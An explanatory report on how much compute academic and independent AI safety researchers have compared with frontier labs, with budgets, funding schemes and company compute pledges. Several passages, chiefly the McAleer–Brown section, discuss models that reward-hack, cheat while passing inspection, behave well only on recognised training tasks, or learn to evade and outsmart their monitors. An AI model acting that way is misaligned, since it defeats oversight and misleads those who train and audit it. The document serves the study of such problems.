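For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academics which GPUs they could use for a project and for how long. They circulated the questionnaire for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers from 35 institutions replied, and most were PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, while the better equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower, and 41% said the cluster could not run one job across several machines.

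In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so most academics could not rent extra chips for a month when an experiment outgrew their own. They were not necessarily short of money. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

Four GPUs are enough for most of the fine-tuning described in earlier sections, but not for much pretraining. In timing tests, Khandelwal and colleagues found that four A100s would need 18 days to train the 1B Pythia model with carefully chosen settings, and 41 days with the default ones. The 6.9B model would take 170 days.

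People who lacked chips may have been more likely to answer such a small survey, but studies of published papers give a similar figure. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 229 first authors about the hardware behind 312 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models. They also extracted GPU counts from thousands of accepted papers. The median was four, and the survey answers were similar. In 46% of the 140 papers with both figures, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated. A survey about finished papers also misses people who abandoned an experiment because they lacked chips.

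*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) collected hardware details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. The median speed of a paper's largest set-up rose from 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, the advertised peak of four A100s. Only 39% of the papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs, so these medians may not represent the others.

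In each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of these papers had 84–90% of the total GPU capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Chen, Bao and colleagues found that, after adjusting for topic and year, papers with ten times as much hardware ranked only 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Citations are a poor measure of whether safety research is useful, but the result suggests that a small compute budget seldom prevents a paper from being influential.

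Khandelwal and colleagues' survey still appears to be the standard source on what compute academics have. Allen and Taufer relied on it in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026), two and a half years after the responses were collected. They also describe shared public clusters that some Americans can apply to use. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. On the older national systems, 71% of users between 2014 and 2023 were at the most research-intensive universities, so although public clusters could reduce inequality in access to compute, they partly reproduce it.

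### Compute or talent

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed researchers in the United States to find out whether compute was the main limit on AI research. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses, most of them collected in June and July 2022. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey were academics.

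Of the researchers surveyed, 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget had doubled, 52% would have hired people first, and about a fifth would have bought compute first. They also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

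Still, 76% of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute, and those who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough in future. The respondents included specialists in robotics and computer vision, and they answered before the release of ChatGPT. Their average view may therefore be a poor guide to the needs of someone who now wants to run reinforcement learning on a large language model, and who more closely resembles the minority who were worried.

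The forum post *Alignment researchers, how useful is extra compute for you?* asked safety researchers directly, to find out whether there was enough demand for an independent organisation to run a shared cluster for academic alignment groups. Neither the post nor its comments give any results. One reply described researchers who could not use free Google chips worth more than $50,000 a month because they could not cover the related cloud charges of less than $500 a month. A small cash grant would have helped them more than a larger allocation of chips.

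*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed experts in AI safety and ethics about barriers to research with human participants. They ranked lack of time first and funding second. The fellowships in the previous section are better evidence on compute. An Anthropic Fellow's $15,000 a month would rent about six H100s around the clock, which together have almost five times the peak speed of the typical academic's four A100s (author's estimate). Safety researchers with such a fellowship are better equipped than most academics, at least for four months.

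### How far that is from a frontier run

Universities once trained many of the largest models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Of those in the top quarter for compute at the time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone produced 16 and universities alone produced one.

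According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The median hardware in Chen, Bao and colleagues' papers grew about 1.7-fold a year. Between 2020 and 2025, these rates would multiply frontier training compute by about 3,100 and the median paper's hardware by 14 (author's estimates). The two quantities are not quite the same, because hardware speed does not include how long the hardware ran, but differences in running time could not plausibly close a gap that large.

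Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI publishes an estimate. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure used for the frontier-scale run in the first section. There is no comparable estimate for the closed models released in 2026, and estimates for older ones are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, it is now near 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (author's estimate), and every share in the next table is about eight times too high.

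| What an outsider has | GPU-hours | FLOP | Share of Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a week | 670 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1/1,700,000 |
| A $100,000 compute grant | 28,700 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1/12,000 |
| A university cluster of 128 H100s for 90 days | 276,000 | 4 × 10²³ | 1/1,300 |
| A $10 million donation | 2.9 million | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 1/120 |
| A national cluster of 10,000 H100s for 90 days | 21.6 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1/16 |

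These are the author's estimates, based on the speed and price assumed in the first section and about 40% of peak speed for the A100s. The author also assumed typical sizes for the grant, the donation and the university cluster. The last row is based on the cluster that Switzerland was preparing for all its universities, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. A single project would not normally get all of it for three months. Apertus, the Swiss 70B model, took about 1/80 of Grok 4's compute.

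The donation looks larger in dollars than in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, so $10 million is 1/49 of the cost but buys only 1/120 of the compute. That works out to about $2 per chip-hour, and each chip did about 40% more useful work per second than assumed in the first section (author's estimates). A company that runs chips on this scale therefore gets about two and a half times as much compute per dollar as an outsider renting by the hour.

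A company's research compute budget is also much larger than the cost of its final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of it went to the final runs of released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A $10 million donation would have equaled about 1/500 of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

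The gap in chips is even wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier. It also estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers. The research half had about 700,000 times the peak speed of four A100s (author's estimate). According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $10 million would cover a little over two hours.

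### The share after three years

Suppose frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year. Chips also improve, and Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices follow, an outsider's share of a frontier run after t years is:

share after t years = share now × (g × 1.49 / 5)^t

Here g is the yearly growth of the outsider's budget, which is 1 if the budget is fixed and 2 if it doubles.

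| Budget | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000, fixed | 1/12,000 | 1/41,000 | 1/140,000 | 1/460,000 |
| $100,000, doubling every year | 1/12,000 | 1/20,000 | 1/34,000 | 1/57,000 |
| $10 million, fixed | 1/120 | 1/410 | 1/1,400 | 1/4,600 |
| $10 million, doubling every year | 1/120 | 1/200 | 1/340 | 1/570 |

These are the author's estimates, with Grok 4 as the starting point. Even a donor whose budget doubles every year, from $10 million to $80 million, ends up with about a fifth of its original share. To keep that share constant, the budget would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's finding that the cost of frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year.

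Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in frontier compute is fourfold to sixfold a year. Across that range, a fixed budget's share would fall by a factor of 19 to 65 in three years, with a central value of 38. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and expects that this lengthening could end around 2027, although developers might compensate with more chips. Without the contribution from longer runs, frontier compute would grow about threefold a year, and a fixed budget's share would fall about eightfold in three years (author's estimates).

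Outsiders can run more experiments even as their share falls. On the same assumptions, $100,000 would pay for six of the first section's 7B pretraining runs three years from now, compared with two today. Outsiders fall behind only on problems that need more compute as frontier models grow.

### McAleer's argument and Brown's disagreements

Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher, believes that alignment is such a problem. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, presented the case on McAleer's behalf in a talk, *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, and said where he disagreed. According to Brown, McAleer starts from how developers used to align language models, which was to pretrain them and then do comparatively short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. McAleer thinks developers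 understand that process fairly well. Newer models go through far more reinforcement learning on long tasks, and he expects this to make them more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align.

He doubts that a little alignment training at the end would be enough, because a model might learn to recognise the tasks used for that training and behave well only on them. He also doubts that a smaller, more trustworthy model can monitor a larger one, because the larger model will eventually be able to outsmart it.

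McAleer therefore wants alignment methods that improve with more reinforcement learning compute, as the models' abilities do. He proposes, for example, a game in which one model, the generator, looks for attempts at a task that cheat but pass inspection, and another, the grader, learns to catch them. Further training should make the grader harder to fool. Developers would then use the grader both in training the main model and in monitoring it afterwards. He also wants model organisms made with large amounts of reinforcement learning, to find out whether misalignment comes from hacking the reward or from pursuing goals over long tasks.

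The game requires a reliable way to tell when the grader is wrong. Brown acknowledged that a grader might become robust on tasks with known answers but still fail on tasks without them, where developers would have to hope that its training carried over. McAleer's other proposal, scalable oversight, is meant for tasks without known answers.

Brown agrees that more capable agents make alignment much harder and that a short final round of training is not enough. But he thinks more reinforcement learning amplifies problems such as reward hacking without fundamentally changing them. He also thinks smaller models may be able to monitor larger ones, because checking work can be easier than doing it.

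The first of these disagreements matters to outside researchers. If Brown is right, a small model shows a weaker form of a large model's problem, and a remedy tested on the small model has a fair chance of helping the large one. If long reinforcement learning produces a different kind of agent, outsiders may be studying the wrong problem. The replications of Anthropic's reward hacking experiment don't settle this, because the open models differed from Claude in training data and methods as well as in compute.

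Experiments on small models have given some evidence for each side of the second disagreement. Wong's probe stopped a 4B model from hacking, but models in later experiments learned to evade better monitors. Nobody has publicly tested a weak monitor against a model that has been through a frontier company's full reinforcement learning.

External researchers could build a small version of McAleer's game for about $2,600, the cost of training an 8B generator and an 8B grader, each for as long as the 8B run in the reinforcement learning section. They could not follow his recommendation at full scale, because using even 1% of Grok 4's training compute for alignment would take 3.5 million GPU-hours and cost about $12 million at the rental price used here (author's estimates).

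If McAleer is right, most of this work has to happen inside the companies, where it competes with other uses of the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how a company might divide its chips, starting from 50% for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. The 5% is assumed, not measured at any company. That share of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would give safety researchers about 87,000 H100s (author's estimate), nearly nine times as many as in the Swiss cluster.

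### The Sweet Lesson

*The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, makes the related but weaker claim that solutions to AI safety should get better with more compute. Both this claim and the title draw on the "Bitter Lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

Several of its examples are methods covered in earlier sections. A longer debate should make a judge more confident of rewarding honesty. A sparse autoencoder should learn the most important features first and finer ones as its compute budget grows, and ARC's search for explanations is meant to work similarly. Another example is the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which would estimate the risk that an action leads to catastrophe. Its estimates should become more accurate the longer it computes.

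Researchers can do all of this without much compute. On this view, theorists should work out what a method would do with unlimited resources and whether that would be safe, and experimenters should check whether real systems meet the theory's assumptions. The theoretical half needs as little compute as the proofs described earlier. The large compute requirement comes later, when a company applies the method to a frontier model.

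Three comments on the post raise difficulties. In one, the commenter points out that RLHF also improves with compute, at least by its own reward score. As training continues, reward hacking keeps the score rising while the quality people care about eventually falls. A developer who only watched the score would think more compute was improving safety. The commenter cites experiments in which larger reward models reduced the gap between score and quality.

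Another commenter asked what was new, since people already call this kind of work "scalable alignment". Someone pointed out in reply that scalable oversight means supervising more capable systems, which differs from reliably turning compute into better alignment, though people often expect methods such as debate to do both.

A modest budget is enough to test whether alignment methods gain from extra compute, and the early results are mixed at best. In the experiments described earlier, longer debates and larger sparse autoencoder dictionaries brought little improvement over the range tested. But the debaters had not been trained to debate, and longer debates might help more if they were.

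To test whether a method improves with compute, a researcher can try it at several scales and fit a curve. With four runs, each using ten times as much compute as the one before, the three smaller runs together take only 11% as much compute as the largest, or 33% with three seeds each.

On a $100,000 budget, the four runs would cover a thousandfold range of compute, but the largest would still be about 13,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run (author's estimates). The researcher would therefore have to extrapolate over a wider range than the one measured. Khatri and colleagues' accurate reinforcement learning forecasts extended only two or three times beyond the data.

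### What small and released models can show

Many outside researchers say they have plenty to do without frontier compute. One respondent to the survey that Gelles and colleagues describe deliberately chose projects that needed little compute and thought there were "several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". The results in earlier sections partly support this. Emergent misalignment appeared in a 0.5B-parameter model, reward hacking in a 4B model and the effects of altered pretraining text in 6.9B models, all on hardware that outsiders could rent.

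Final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' research compute, so much of what the companies learn about training must come from smaller experiments. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues, which Meta's resources made possible, used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute, even if each of the run's newer chips is counted as two and a half H100s (author's estimate). A university cluster could supply that much. But outsiders, unlike the companies, usually can't check their conclusions on the next large model.

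Experiments on small models are most convincing when they show that something can happen. A single 4B model that learns to cheat proves that the training method does not prevent cheating. The experiments are much less convincing when an effect fails to appear, as when training on insecure code did not misalign some small models, or when they suggest that a remedy works. For example, Anthropic's agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked well on a 4B student but gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4.

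### Questions that need scale and questions that need access

Outsiders could not have run the test behind that failed transfer, because only Anthropic had the model's parameters and its production training system. Fine-tuning a model of Claude Sonnet 4's class takes little compute compared with training one. For many questions about large models, outsiders are likewise limited by access rather than compute. The table assumes a model that uses 300 billion parameters per token and, for the first three rows, chips running at a tenth of their usual speed.

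| Question about a frontier model | What outsiders lack | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe detect harmful requests? | The model's activations | $26 |
| Does fine-tuning on insecure code misalign it? | Permission to fine-tune it | $90 |
| At which of 50 checkpoints did a trait appear? | The checkpoints | $730 |
| Does it misbehave on long tasks with tools? | The model, if it is unreleased | $4,250 |
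| Does using 1% of its training compute for alignment help? | Chips, training tasks and the model | $12 million |
| Would different pretraining text change its behaviour? | Chips and training data | $980 million |

The author estimated these figures from the datasets in earlier sections, a million tokens of test questions per checkpoint, and the price of 500 agent attempts with Claude Opus. The last row covers two training runs, each at Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The work in the first three rows also requires enough chips to hold the model in memory, but only for a few hours.

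A larger grant would not help with the first three questions unless the developer opened its model. The last two would need a huge grant as well, because an open model alone would help little. Open-weight models are popular partly because they already remove the access problem for many questions. Hao and colleagues found that the Llama family was the most used in foundation model research. Besiroglu and colleagues describe the same shift after Google released its language model BERT in 2018, when the number of papers studying it at a leading conference more than tripled in two years.

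*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides what outside evaluators of closed models need into access to the model, information about it, and time. A lack of any of these can limit a study. An evaluator who does not know how the company trained the model may misread its behaviour, and a few days is too short for tests that involve long tasks or several rounds of experiments.

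Some questions combine both problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, and that the cost of training such a model rules out independent replication. If a dangerous trait first appears in one of these systems, outsiders cannot afford to reproduce it, but with enough access they could still study it for roughly the cost of the first four rows.

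## How funders and laboratories use compute estimates

A funder has to decide how much compute to grant before anyone knows how many runs a project will need, and it often has little information except the applicant's own estimate. It can give money, cloud credits or time on reserved chips.

### What applicants must estimate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and charities. According to its website, *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million). At that exchange rate, the grants ranged from about $67,000 to $1.34 million.

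The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked applicants to its Alignment Project to estimate their costs in two stages. The first budget needed only a rough figure, and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 200 words for it, compared with 500 for the research problem. Shortlisted applicants then had about a month to prepare an itemised budget with help from an AISI researcher, and a separate panel assessed it. AISI's *How to apply* lists compute requirements among the factors that shaped each award, which could combine cash, credits and expert advice.

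*The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed grants to pay for cloud computing in proportion to the length of the project, and for equipment used mainly for the project, minus any resale value. It excluded contingencies, so applicants could not budget a reserve for runs that might go wrong.

According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a team whose compute estimate proved too low could request more money by submitting a new budget and a justification. AISI did not guarantee extra funding. If the team could not finish, AISI could end the grant or demand a partial refund after a formal review. AISI paid monthly in arrears and made advance payments only in exceptional cases, so the researchers' institution usually had to pay the cloud bill before AISI reimbursed it.

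Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025), with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and only those invited to continue had to supply a budget. They could apply for research expenses alone, such as cloud computing or access to commercial models, and the foundation expected to decide some of those requests faster. Proposals for a more transparent kind of language model had to aim for at least "a Pythia-level model". A single training run of the 6.9B Pythia model would cost about $30,000, not counting pilot runs.

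At the smallest scale, BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, reimburses participants for $50–100 of initial experiments and up to $500 once they have promising results. It asks for a rough cost estimate and suggests using a language model to calculate it.

### Money, credits or reserved chips

Donated credits save the funder cash but may be worth less to researchers than their face value. A researcher with $10,000 in cash could rent about 2,900 H100-hours at $3.49 each, while $10,000 in credits from Amazon, the Alignment Project's main compute supplier, would cover about 1,450 at the list price of $6.88 (author's estimates). Credits also can't pay for a project's other needs.

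Reserved chips suit projects that need many chips at once, or groups that share them. According to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.44 million over three years for a cluster to serve Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. At $3.49 an hour per chip, the same amount would now rent about 16 H100s around the clock for three years (author's estimate). A shared cluster saves money only if its users keep it busy, and someone has to maintain it.

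Some funders let applicants ask for the specific kinds of support they lack. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, open until 31 October 2026, takes separate requests for money, office space and compute. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered compute and credits as well as software engineering support, which could help a team that has never run a job across many machines.

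Funders can also hold back part of a grant until they know more. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million depending on hiring success and compute needs. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to the funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Few people may therefore check an estimate, so there is good reason to show the number of runs, the hours per run and the price separately.

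### A budget for a fine-tuning study

Suppose a researcher wants to test three remedies for emergent misalignment in a 32B model. The researcher needs five models for insecure code and five for bad medical advice: an untreated model, a harmless control and one model per remedy. With five seeds each, that makes 50 fine-tuned models.

| Item | Models | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the main experiment | 50 | 135 | $470 |
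| Generating and judging answers | 50 | 6 | $140 |
| Pilots, including tests | 25 | 70 | $310 |
| One check with full fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | $100 |
| Reserve | | | $810 |
| Total | | | $1,830 |

The author estimated these figures from the costs in the section on model organisms. With the reserve, the total is three times the cost of the main experiment, the same ratio as in Wong's reward hacking project.

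The chip speed is the least certain number. The table assumes a tenth of the usual speed, and at the usual speed the main training would cost $47 instead of $470. A timed pilot of less than an hour would give a better figure than any formula. But the whole reserve costs less than six hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, so a funder has little to gain from disputing the amount.

The total is too small for either large fund to consider on its own, but it is more than three times BlueDot's limit. Compute for a study like this usually has to come from a larger grant that also covers pay, or from another small-grants programme.

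### A budget for a pretraining study

A pretraining study needs a more careful budget. Suppose a team wants to know whether a 6.9B model behaves better if its pretraining text includes documents about well-behaved AI. The team trains two models with the documents and two without.

| Item | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots with a 690M model | 12 | 1,900 | $6,600 |
| Pilots that continue training a finished 6.9B model | 10 | 290 | $1,000 |
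| Generating 11 billion tokens of documents | | | $4,400 |
| Main runs | 4 | 80,000 | $279,000 |
| Instruction training and tests | 4 | 400 | $1,400 |
| Reserve for two more main runs | 2 | 40,000 | $140,000 |
| Total | | 122,600 | $432,000 |

These are also the author's estimates, based on the 20,000 GPU-hours that Tice and colleagues gave for a full run instead of the 15,800 calculated with the 6ND rule.

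The size of the reserve depends on how often runs fail. Two of the ten 410M runs in PolyPythias went wrong. If 6.9B runs fail as often, which nobody has measured, the chance that all four main runs succeed is only 41%. One spare run raises the chance of four successful runs to 74%, and two raise it to 90% (author's estimates). The team should decide in advance what counts as a failure, or it may be tempted to replace runs whose results it dislikes.

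The Alignment Project bans contingency costs, but a team could reasonably present a fifth run as an expected cost, because with a 20% failure rate it needs five runs on average to get four good ones. A sixth run would be harder to justify because it is insurance. The four main runs would take 26 days on 128 chips, and with payment in arrears the university could owe $279,000 before the first reimbursement. An advance or a block of credits would avoid this, although the full budget would use about $848,000 in credits at Amazon's list price.

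A funder could instead pay for the study in stages. The pilots and documents cost $12,000, less than 3% of the total, and could show whether the documents have any effect before the funder commits the rest. The pilots can't fully predict the main result, though. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories about misaligned AI had a different lasting effect when the model read them only late in training.

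### What Nvidia's $250 million could buy

In October 2026, Nvidia pledged compute worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project. Most of the compute will go to the wider research community, and a share will go to Imperial College London and to groups led by Oxford and University College London. British cloud companies that work with Nvidia will supply the chips, but the companies and commercial terms are still to be agreed.

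The terms matter because Nvidia has promised a dollar value rather than a number of chips. At $3.49 an hour, $50 million buys 14.3 million H100-hours, enough to run about 1,640 chips for a year. At $6.88 an hour, it buys about half as many.

| Work | Cost | Number that $50 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Wong's whole reward hacking project | $7,900 | 6,300 |
| Gemma Scope | $158,000 | 320 |
| The sample pretraining study, with its reserve | $432,000 | 116 |
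| Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning study | $1.4 million | 36 |
| A 70B model trained like Apertus | $21 million | 2.4 |
| The frontier-scale run in the first section | $1.2 billion | 0.04 |

These are the author's estimates at the lower price. If the compute a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, the fifth year's $50 million will buy about five times as much as the first year's.

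Using this much compute would take about 280 researchers a full year at the Anthropic Fellows' compute allowance of $15,000 a month. Paying them at the fellows' rate would cost $56 million (both figures are the author's estimates). Nvidia is offering only compute, so other funders would have to cover salaries. The chips also don't provide access to closed models, so most of the work would have to use open-weight ones.

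A strict reading of the restriction to agents would exclude several of the projects in the table. Wong's model wrote short programs without acting as an agent, Gemma Scope interprets language models in general, and the pretraining study tests how a model answers written scenarios. Weak-to-strong experiments and most debate studies would not qualify either. The restriction would hurt pretraining research most, because outsiders can afford many of the other projects without Nvidia. But Nvidia may interpret the restriction loosely, since it also lists the security of open models among the aims, and one of the groups it names, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, works on new AI architectures.

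### Whether donors should pay for what companies already do

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good, would give very little to compute-heavy experiments. AI companies already run many of them, so a donor may be paying for results that a company has or soon will have. Some critics also doubt that experiments on current models address the central danger. They expect that danger to come from a sudden jump in ability that makes methods tested on weaker models fail.

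OpenAI partly agrees with the first argument. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI thinks frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on large-scale computing. But it still considers independent work essential because outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit a company's plans. It expects the Alignment Project to support fields such as game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, which mostly need little compute.

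A better reason for donors to pay for compute is that someone outside the companies needs to check their claims. Golechha and colleagues checked Anthropic's work on reward hacking and found a weaker effect in open models. Donors also can't rely on results that companies keep private. The objection to donor funding is stronger for an experiment that a company is likely to run and publish anyway, especially if the company can use a much larger model.

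The second argument applies even to independent research. If the danger can't be found by studying current models, more experiments on them won't help, whoever pays. A donor who believes this has reason to prefer theory, which also costs less.

### Pledges inside the companies

The companies face a similar decision on a much larger scale. Their safety researchers compete for chips with paying customers and with colleagues building more capable models. The economist Li Gan lists several proposals for dividing compute in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

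In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. Unnamed people familiar with the team told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

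Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the safety team's share of compute would have shrunk as the company's total grew, because the pledge covered only compute OpenAI already had. If a company's total quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2025, a team given 20% of the chips in the first year has 5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.3% in the fourth (author's estimates).

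Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research and development budgets should go to safety and ethical use, an amount that would grow with a company's spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. A third of that would be about $1.7 billion, 33 times Nvidia's yearly donation. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, along with limits on the models used for research and a monthly ceiling on risk.

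Current shares appear to be much lower than a third. According to Anthropic figures cited by Gan, safety took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use at $5.93 billion in the first half of that year. If all of that counts as research compute and the week was typical, safety research used about $360 million of compute in those six months (author's estimate). That is a small amount for Anthropic but a very large one for outside researchers, which gives some support to donors who would leave compute-heavy work to the companies.

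### Where extra safety compute should come from

Gan's model starts from the shares given earlier: 50% of compute for capability research, 45% for customers and an assumed 5% for safety research, close to Anthropic's reported figure. The model covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the risk of losing control of AI during that period without hurting customers too much.

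A company can take extra safety compute from customers, who then get less service while new capabilities arrive on schedule, or from capability research, which delays those capabilities. Halving capability research's share of compute delays the end of the period by about four months. Safety researchers get more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but the company also operates models at each dangerous level for longer. Customers lose too, because better models arrive later, as does the compute freed when capability research ends.

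The extra compute should come from the source that removes more risk for each unit of service customers lose. In Gan's baseline, this depends on the share of compute that customers can use once capability research has finished. If that share is above 63.5%, delay makes customers lose a lot of service, so the extra compute should come from them. Below 63.5%, some should come from capability research as well.

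The rule also depends on how much compute already goes to research. Capability research becomes the better source of safety compute when its share exceeds 64%, even if customers could use all the compute this frees. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes safety work and internal use, but if most of it was capability research, then capability research is the better source under the model.

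How much the extra compute helps depends on another assumption. Half of what safety researchers learn at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns:

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only 21%, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by 50%. Gan did not derive this formula from research projects like those in earlier sections. Theorists would gain less from extra chips than the formula implies, and people who pretrain models might gain more.

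The risk figures are less precise than they look. In the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and falls to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of their services during the period and the company spends the extra safety compute mostly early on. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also gives a figure of 40% with stronger safety rules. Gan interprets the 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to set how productive safety research is. The fall to 51% therefore follows largely from those judgements, and Gan does not present any of these figures as estimates. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. The 63.5% threshold is the same in both cases, so the choice of source doesn't depend on which starting risk is right.

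### What counts as safety compute

The model also assumes that a regulator can see what each chip is doing. Gan cites work showing that outsiders can detect and count compute, that chip monitoring could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can distinguish training from inference, but none of this shows whether a training run is for safety.

Compute spent on alignment often also serves capabilities or commercial goals. Screening out hacked attempts also helped Wong's model solve more problems, and SAEPO used a sparse autoencoder to speed up reinforcement learning. RLHF makes models follow instructions, which also makes them easier to sell.

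Suppose a company uses 5% of its compute for safety research with no commercial use and another 15% for training that makes its products both safer and better. It could honestly report a safety share of 5% or 20%, depending on whether it counts the training. If it were required to devote 20% to safety, it could comply by changing its definition of safety work, without changing how it uses its compute.

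If safety work also makes models more capable, giving it more compute can bring forward the dangers the work is meant to reduce. Gan finds that a company loses little by fixing its shares before it knows how well safety research works, but only if that research doesn't also advance capabilities.

The AI Futures Project's condition that safety research be transparent would help, because outsiders could then examine the work a company counted as safety research. A company could list each project with its purpose, its GPU-hours and its published results. An auditor would still have to judge whether the company would have run the same jobs for commercial reasons.
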